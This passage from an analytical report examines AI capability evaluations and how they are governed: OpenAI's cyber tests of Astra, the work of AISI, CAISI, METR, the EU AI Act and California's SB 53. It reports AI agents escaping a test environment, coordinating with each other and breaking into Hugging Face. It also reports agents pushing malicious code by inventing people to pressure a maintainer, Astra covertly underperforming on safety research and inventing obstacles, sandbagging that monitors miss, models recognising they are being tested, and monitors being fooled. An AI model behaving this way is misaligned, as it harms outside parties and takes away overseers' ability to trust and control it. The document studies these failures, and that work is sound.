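OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's strongest released model at the time, and generated far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results removed much of the doubt about whether Astra was relying on memory. But the test covered only one piece of software and gave the model a known flaw to start from, whereas the Critical threshold concerns unknown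 flaws in many systems.

The expert assessment came closer. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, some common research tools and the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including a browser and an operating system. They supervised the work but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the specialists found that their copy lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

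Irregular, an outside security company, tested the models on 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in Irregular's "Elite" group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Together these results show that Astra could attack some well-defended systems without help. They are less convincing as evidence that it could attack "many", as OpenAI's definition requires, because OpenAI gave details of only two targets and no overall success rate, and the definition doesn't say how many systems are enough. OpenAI was still right to treat the model as Critical, because its framework is meant to prevent severe harm and by September the evidence was much stronger than a precaution requires.

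OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the danger to concluding that it was present. Anthropic never settled the matter for Opus 4, because that would have taken long laboratory trials with people. Cyber evaluators can have a model attack real software in a laboratory and see whether the attack works, so they depend much less on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

### When the test is the danger

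Realistic cyber tests are also hazardous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, another benchmark of software attacks, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

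A model is more dangerous during elicitation, when its safeguards are off, than the version customers use. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Biology question sets carry less of this risk because a dangerous answer does no harm until a person acts on it, whereas an agent in a cyber test can do the harm itself.

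OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and staff use of its models, and it didn't cover every run in which a model had tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI has since built offline environments for training and testing, which it described in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. When it set its strongest models to attack the boundaries, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Evaluators must therefore contain a model before they can safely test how capable it is, but they need to know how capable it is to decide how strongly to contain it. The cautious solution is to design the containment for a model much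 more capable than expected and to begin with short runs that people watch closely.

News coverage gave different causes for the August slowdown. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) linked it to the escape, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) traced the first paused work to the finding about Astra. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's own posts make it possible to separate most of the steps.

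| Step | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stop research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Break-in |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Break-in |
| Monitor all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests of models at Sol's level or above | Break-in |
| Monitor every use of Astra with tools | Astra finding |
| Pause Astra work that fell short of the stricter security requirements | Astra finding |
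| Restrict access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Astra finding |
| Hold back the largest training run | Both |

An accident led to the two-week pause, so the pause is poor evidence that capability thresholds can stop a company's training. The accident also exposed a weakness in the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical and took no part in the break-in, so the agents responsible were below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI seems to have accepted that this requirement came too late, since its new monitoring rule starts with models as capable as Sol, which it had rated only High.

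### Three decisions from one finding

OpenAI used the finding about Astra to decide how to secure the model during development, which safeguards to release it with, and who could use its advanced cyber abilities.

The finding supports the first decision well, since isolating the model is a precaution the company can relax later if the danger turns out to be smaller. But OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and the security work delayed its research.

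OpenAI also had Sandbox Bench, which suited this decision better than ExploitBench did. Its 22 challenges involve software like that in the company's internal systems. Astra broke through in 10 of them and Sol in one. Further layers of protection surround this software, so the result doesn't mean that Astra could have escaped from OpenAI. But engineers could immediately use the result to decide which parts to strengthen, so the test was formative as well as a warning.

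Choosing safeguards for release also requires testing the safeguards themselves. Since 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has reviewed separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before making a recommendation, as the company explained when it updated the framework.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), while Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra because the programs that wrote the prompts had instructions to defeat earlier models, as OpenAI acknowledges. Astra's score is still informative, since half the prompts came from an attacking program whose output OpenAI hadn't used in training. The test covered the model alone, without the filters around it. Four outside companies tested the model with its filters and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks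 in its own searches and took steps to block them.

The third decision needed a different kind of evidence from the first two. At launch, OpenAI reserved Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will prioritise fixing it. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The restriction therefore denies a useful ability to every defender outside the programme. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would prevent some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

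The capability finding is a reason to restrict access, but it doesn't help OpenAI decide who should get it. That decision depends on how reliably the company can identify honest applicants, how many defenders it turns away, and how soon attackers will get similar abilities elsewhere. The published tests measure none of these. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company also has a commercial interest in the decision.

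### Would Astra attack without permission?

After the break-in, OpenAI needed to know what its models would do as well as what they could do. A model built for long tasks had recently failed during internal use in ways that no test before deployment had caught, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described in July. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to write new tests.

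It did the same after Hugging Face. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second target, a "honeypot", in the systems surrounding each one. A model could get the answer by breaking into the honeypot, but it had no permission to attack it. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, so the value of this result depends on how separate the test was from the training. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how separate each of its main tests was.

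| Test | Sol | Astra | Relation to Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted system outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | Built after the break-in; no training tasks made to imitate it |
| Tries to get around a reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | Built after training ended |
| Tries to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | Built after training ended |

The two tests built after training ended were held out, at least from Astra's training. OpenAI gives a weaker assurance about the honeypot. It says that it didn't train on imitations of the test, but doesn't say that the test was built after training or that its scores had no influence on which version of Astra to release. The honeypot result is good evidence that Astra learned something more general than a list of forbidden actions, but OpenAI says that training penalised similar behaviour in other tasks, so a very low rate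 isn't surprising.

The 19% may be the most useful figure in the table. It comes from a held-out test on which Astra still fails, so OpenAI can use the test to measure further progress. Most of the test situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the failures.

AISI, an outside evaluator, simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra made unauthorised attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), including attempts to get malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled the internet out more clearly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. AISI's scenario resembles the July accident at least as closely as the honeypot does, so the honeypot's result of zero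 doesn't generalise very far.

Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes detected mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the environment as simulated, the 12% figure is much less alarming. But AISI pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly identified real environments as simulated before doing harm.

The same awareness of being tested weakens the reassuring results, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo Research's samples. Apollo, which had only three days with the model, again declined to treat low rates of bad behaviour as substantial evidence.

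OpenAI's best evidence came from 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It had both Astra and Sol continue each task from the same point. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to be chance. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, but Astra's advantage was about the same in tasks where neither model mentioned it. However, the comparison covers everyday engineering, where serious misbehaviour is rare, while the July agents were attacking very hard targets.

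In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket criticised OpenAI for omitting the less favourable outside findings from its launch announcement. OpenAI included them in the system card, which far fewer customers read.

OpenAI disclosed at launch, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra's written reasoning was less useful than Sol's for catching misconduct. It justified releasing Astra anyway by pointing to the model's better results on tests of whether it respected restrictions. OpenAI was therefore relying more on behaviour in tests just as models were getting better at recognising tests and controlling what they revealed.

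### Low scores and silent underperformance

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research. Sol completed about the same share under both descriptions.

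The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought a model might be right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Astra had instead appeared to try. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop, and the company didn't find its exact cause. AISI's tests before the release had found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI already knew that Astra could underperform undetected if told to. In an experiment for the system card, researchers told Astra to do badly on WMDP, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming. The November finding showed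 that Astra sometimes held back without being told to.

This problem doesn't affect the cyberattack rating, because a model can't fake a working attack on a real browser. But it casts doubt on OpenAI's judgments that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), because OpenAI based those judgments on low scores.

This error can be large when a model refuses to answer. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% at which OpenAI becomes concerned. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI could make this correction because refusals are visible, but the same correction isn't possible when a model gives a worse answer without saying so.

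None of this shows that Astra held back on those tests. For its tests of the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also used a version of the model without the usual refusals, and the gap it reported in November concerned safety research. But a developer that relies on a low score now has to show that the score reflects what the model can do. It can use OpenAI's method of giving the model the same task under several descriptions, or it can test earlier checkpoints. The gap in Astra's work grew during reinforcement learning, so a final model that does worse than its earlier versions on a dangerous task is worth investigating.

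### Safety cases before training

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of a particular activity are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

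A safety case is a better response to the July break-in than a new capability threshold. The agents did harm below the Critical level, in an environment that was easier to escape than their developers believed. A safety case would require the developer to explain beforehand why the environment is secure, who is watching it, and what happens if the model is more capable than expected. It would also combine evidence about capability, containment and behaviour, none of which is enough without the others.

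OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Under the current framework, the same management that wants a training run to continue would decide whether the argument for continuing is good enough. The company has also loosened its rules before. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

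Sceptics doubted that the August measures were much of a slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some models and some work, but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. OpenAI can reply that it held back its largest run and accepted real delays, but smaller-scale training continued throughout.

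OpenAI's latest proposal would also apply to its competitors. Because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary from 1 December, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing. Astra would be a hard case for such a check because OpenAI released it knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

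## Evaluations made for governments and the public

Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of the tests that informed the Opus 4 and Astra releases, and their executives acted on the results. Governments need evidence about the same models for other decisions, such as whether to pass a law, warn hospitals about a new kind of attack or order a company to withdraw a product. Some of the bodies that gather this evidence can only pass it on, while others can require a developer to answer questions or change its products.

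| Body | Can it demand information from a developer? | What can it do about a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Tell the developer, the government and the public |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Advise the developer and the US government |
| European Commission | Yes | Restrict or recall the model in the EU, and fine the developer |
| State of California | Yes, the reports that SB 53 lists | Seek penalties if the developer breaks the law or its own published framework |
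| METR | No | Publish its findings |

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), as it was then called, in November 2023 to help officials understand advanced AI well enough to make policy about it. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute's research would inform British and international policy and provide technical tools for regulation. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* added that a state evaluator's tests can use national security information that private evaluators seldom have.

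AISI shares its findings with AI companies, national security agencies and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The companies use them to strengthen safeguards and decide about deployment, but AISI doesn't make those decisions.

The UK AI Security Institute can't block a release or require developers to show it a model. It relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and changing that would take legislation.

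In September 2026, goodwill seems not to have been enough to secure AISI's access to new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Yet METR, a private American non-profit, published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day. It made the evaluation in partnership with Anthropic and apparently had access that the British government lacked.

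The White House later dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Customers had already been using the September models for almost three weeks, so AISI's results came too late to influence those launches. The minister also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but AISI had no power to enforce this. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government is considering stronger legal protections, including ways to identify and report near misses.

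### AISI's accident and the pause in its cyber tests

In July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, AISI tested seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. The models had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the 122 attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

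In the worst attempt, an agent attacked an open-source project by submitting harmful code and inventing several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents the internet access they used, so they had not broken out of their test environment.

Nine of the 10 attempts were among the 43 made by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 made by GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine are 21% of Mythos 5's attempts, but that is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way. They were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, which made it look impossible for agents to succeed without exceeding their instructions. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had what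 they needed.

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough. It also had no real-time monitoring designed for the test. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour.

AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its work.

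The pause was justified but badly timed, because it covered much of the period in which OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical and then released it. AISI ran other tests on Astra before the launch, but it published the results from its hardest cyber range only on 1 December, three months after the launch. The simulated network in that test had stronger defences than earlier ones, and AISI had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, and that Sol never did. These results independently support OpenAI's rating and can help defenders prepare and officials judge how fast the danger is growing, but they came too late to affect whether customers got Astra.

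### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AISI's American counterpart, a small division of the Commerce Department, was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in July 2026, when the two published a joint assessment of the model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench and gives a margin of error for each score. Officials need comparisons like this to judge how far one developer is behind another. But OpenAI later suspected contamination on ExploitBench, which is a public benchmark, and any flaws in a public test also affect the government evaluations that use it.

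By November, news reports were calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff had also begun to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026).

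The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not disclose the document, the measures or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Patton would see one advantage in this arrangement, because evaluators work closely with people who may act on their findings. Secrecy can also keep attackers from learning details of attacks. But Congress, the states and the public can't use results they never see, or check whether the White House acted on unwelcome ones. The government could publish the testing rules and a short verdict on each model without revealing how to carry out an attack.

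### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 of the Act gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- Evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave.
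- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
- Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The provider must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act doesn't name a benchmark or set a score at which a model is too dangerous to sell.

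The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of the details. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must also define levels of risk in advance, say which levels they will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

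The Code also sets rules for the quality of the tests. Evaluators must elicit a model's abilities as well as likely attackers could. Companies must bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. These rules deal with two common causes of false negatives, weak elicitation and testers who hope for a low score. But each company sets its own risk levels, so the limits can differ between companies that follow the Code.

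The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can require a company to provide documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access.

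These powers are much stronger than AISI's, but they don't create a release gate like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A company can launch a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission will usually be deciding about a product that people already use. This makes a missed danger more serious, because an order to withdraw a model can't undo harm the model has already done or retrieve published weights.

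### The first enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission first used its new powers in response to the summer's accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

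In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Commission therefore cannot act on the accidents, since both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the accidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

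Article 55 gives the second view some support because it requires providers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of selling and using it. The mention of development would mean little if the law didn't apply before release. The lawyers can reply that the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, so a company has no such duties for a model it hasn't released. On that reading, the answer could depend on whether the agents were running on a model already on sale.

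If the lawyers are right, the Commission can ask for the results of a dangerous test once the model is on sale, but it can't ask whether the company ran the test safely. It would also have little authority over a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use. The accidents suggest that both gaps are serious.

### California's SB 53 and the developer's own rules

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, leaves the choice of tests to developers. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has a catastrophic capability, which safeguards it uses, and how it manages the risks of internal use. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators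 were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies a way to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

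In Patton's terms, SB 53 is mainly a tool for accountability. The state can penalise a company for publishing a false statement or breaking its own framework, but not for having a lenient one. A company therefore takes on more legal risk the more it promises, which gives cautious companies a reason to make vaguer promises. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the questions California still has to settle include how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail will largely determine how much anyone can verify.

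The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's Act. The main pressure on companies probably comes from publicity and from the evidence the law gives others, such as a lawyer whose client was harmed.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The law requires companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Without better evaluation, the state will have to trust much of what companies report without being able to verify it.

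### METR's move from models to companies

METR has published 15 reports on the abilities of particular models since March 2023. It worked with the developer on 12 of them. It wrote the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, without the companies' involvement. Most of the reports assess what a model can do around the time of its release.

In early 2026, METR assessed whole companies for the first time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used AI agents. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and whether the company could find and stop it.

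The answer depends on more than a model's abilities, so METR combined several kinds of evidence. It measured capability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, it relied less on tests of what a model tends to do than on real incidents, some of which companies reported privately. It also examined how well the companies monitored their agents.

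According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR published the report in May. The Hugging Face break-in two months later makes the warning look sound, although it didn't match METR's scenario exactly. But METR could not require any of the four companies to act on the warning, and no regulator had to respond.

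Assessing a company makes more sense than assessing a model when the danger comes from internal use. Staff may use a model for months before its release, several models may work together, and the company's monitoring matters as much as any one model. METR thinks these periodic assessments are much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual report on one model at launch. It carried out a second exercise between August and October. A company-wide assessment is less useful to an executive deciding whether to release a particular model next week, so METR still reports on individual models.

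METR says it publishes its work so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. Patton would consider this description of the users too vague, and none of them was waiting for the result to make a decision. The report was mainly suited to conceptual use, meaning that it could change how people think about internal AI agents. A regulator could make such reports more directly useful by stating in advance which findings would lead to an inspection.

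### What a regulator needs from a test

A company can compare a new model with its own older ones even if nobody else uses the same methods, but a regulator has to compare models from different companies, and differences in method can easily reverse their ranking. A higher token limit alone can make the same model look far more capable, as it did in AISI's cyber evaluations. Suppose one developer tests a strong model with a low limit and reports that it can complete 2-hour tasks, while a rival tests a weaker model with a high limit and reports 8 hours. A regulator who looked only at the reported figures would wrongly conclude that the rival's model was the more dangerous one.

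AISI has warned policymakers that cheaper evaluations may understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator could require every developer to report results at the same few token limits. Shared software also helps, and several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing program.

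Independence is harder to arrange, because few people have the necessary skills and they move between the organisations involved. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens from them. The European AI Office pays it for technical advice. AISI has said it intends to have METR review the July accident, so METR would be reviewing one of its own funders. METR says that it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account, but it doesn't give them an independent second opinion.

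A regulator also needs to know which assumptions a company's interpretation of a result depends on. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success proves that a model can do at least that much. But a low score is only as reliable as the company's assumptions about how well it elicited the model's abilities, whether the model deliberately underperformed, and how closely the test resembles the real task. People inside the company may know how safe those assumptions are, but an official who sees only the score does not. For example, METR's conclusion that monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work relied partly on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look readable. METR listed those statements as evidence, so a regulator knows to check them.

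Finally, the regulator needs the results while it can still act on them. The Commission sent its requests for information roughly three months after the Hugging Face break-in. That may be fast enough to punish a failure or change a company's practices, but it is too slow for deciding whether to restrict a new model, since the developer may have released the next one by then.

### Company tests, separate tests and evaluators on the inside

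The simplest way for a regulator to get results in time is to use the company's own tests. The company already has the unfiltered model, the earlier checkpoints and staff who know how to get the best performance from them. It also has secure computers for running the tests, and AISI's accident shows that a government evaluator can't assume it has these. Repeating all the tests would be expensive and might delay the release of useful models.

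A regulator can check some of this work by reading a small random sample of transcripts. If a company grades several thousand test runs and wrongly marks 2% of them as harmless, a regulator who reads 150 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors (1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95). The regulator needs the transcripts rather than the summary scores, and has to choose them without the company's help.

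Reading transcripts won't reveal a dangerous ability that the company's test never brought out. The tasks the company chooses, the effort it puts into bringing out the ability and the cut-off it sets can all favour a result that suits it, without anyone recording a false score. Bank supervisors face a similar difficulty when they rely on risk models that the banks built themselves.

A separate test can catch what the first one missed. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models and cleared 90% of harmless ones was worthless. Following it gave an expected loss of 5.2 units, compared with 5 for using the safeguards every time. Now suppose that a government runs a second test with the same accuracy, and that the developer adds safeguards if either result is positive. If the two tests make their errors independently, they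 catch 96% of dangerous models between them (1 − 0.2²) and clear 81% of harmless ones (0.9²). The expected loss is

0.2 × 0.96 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.04 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.19 × 5 ≈ 2.5 units.

Two tests that are useless separately can halve the loss when the developer uses both. The benefit depends on the tests making different mistakes. If the government repeats the developer's questions with the same settings, it will miss mostly the same dangerous models and learn very little. A model that deliberately underperforms could also defeat both tests. A government with a limited budget should therefore spend it on different tasks and elicitation methods, and leave the routine benchmarks to the developer.

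Evaluators placed inside a company can have the company's access while keeping some of the independence of a separate test. In 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very difficult for them.

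An outsider with access only to a public version of the model could not have run this test. Anthropic's engineers learned from the result which monitors to repair, and outside readers learned that the company's protection depended heavily on being able to read its models' reasoning. OpenAI later disclosed that Astra's reasoning was less useful than Sol's for catching misconduct, which is more worrying given this finding.

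Companies still choose which embedded evaluators to admit, and they can limit what evaluators see or decline to invite them back. Evaluators who spend weeks with a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI will face the same pressures. A law could reduce these pressures by letting a public body choose the evaluators and by guaranteeing evaluators access and the right to publish, except for details that would help an attacker. Evaluators would also need a way to report an urgent danger directly to someone with the power to stop the work, since a published report may take months.

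## School tests used to judge schools and teachers

American and English schools used one set of test results for several decisions long before AI companies did, and researchers have measured some of the consequences. In the first decades after the Second World War, American schools gave standardised tests mainly to find out what pupils knew. Publishers sold the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, for example, for diagnosing each pupil's strengths and weaknesses. Low scores had few direct consequences, so teachers had little reason to raise scores for their own sake.

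*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes how the stakes of school tests rose in stages. Pressure began to build with the minimum-competency tests of the 1970s. In the 1990s, Kentucky and other states rewarded or punished schools according to how each year's pupils scored compared with the previous year's. From 2002, the No Child Left Behind Act required states that took the largest share of aid under the act to do a version of this. Many states later used pupils' scores to rate individual teachers. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, Kentucky's sanctions included taking over a school, and a computer error once cost some schools their reward money until the state corrected it.

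Koretz (2013), in *Learning From Research on Test Based Accountability*, compares a test to an opinion poll because a test can include only a small part of a subject. Before Colombia's 2010 presidential election, pollsters asked 2,000 people how they would vote. Their answers mattered only because they probably resembled everyone else's. A campaign that knew whom the pollsters would call could spend all its money on those people and win the poll but still lose the election. Teachers under pressure to raise scores have a similar opportunity, because they can usually predict much of what a test will cover.

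### One result and fourteen uses

In *Evaluating assessment systems*, a report for a parliamentary inquiry, Newton (2007) listed 22 uses of assessment results. He thought England's national curriculum tests probably served at least 14 of them, legitimately or not. They included setting targets for pupils, choosing a school, allocating money, identifying failing schools and judging government policy.

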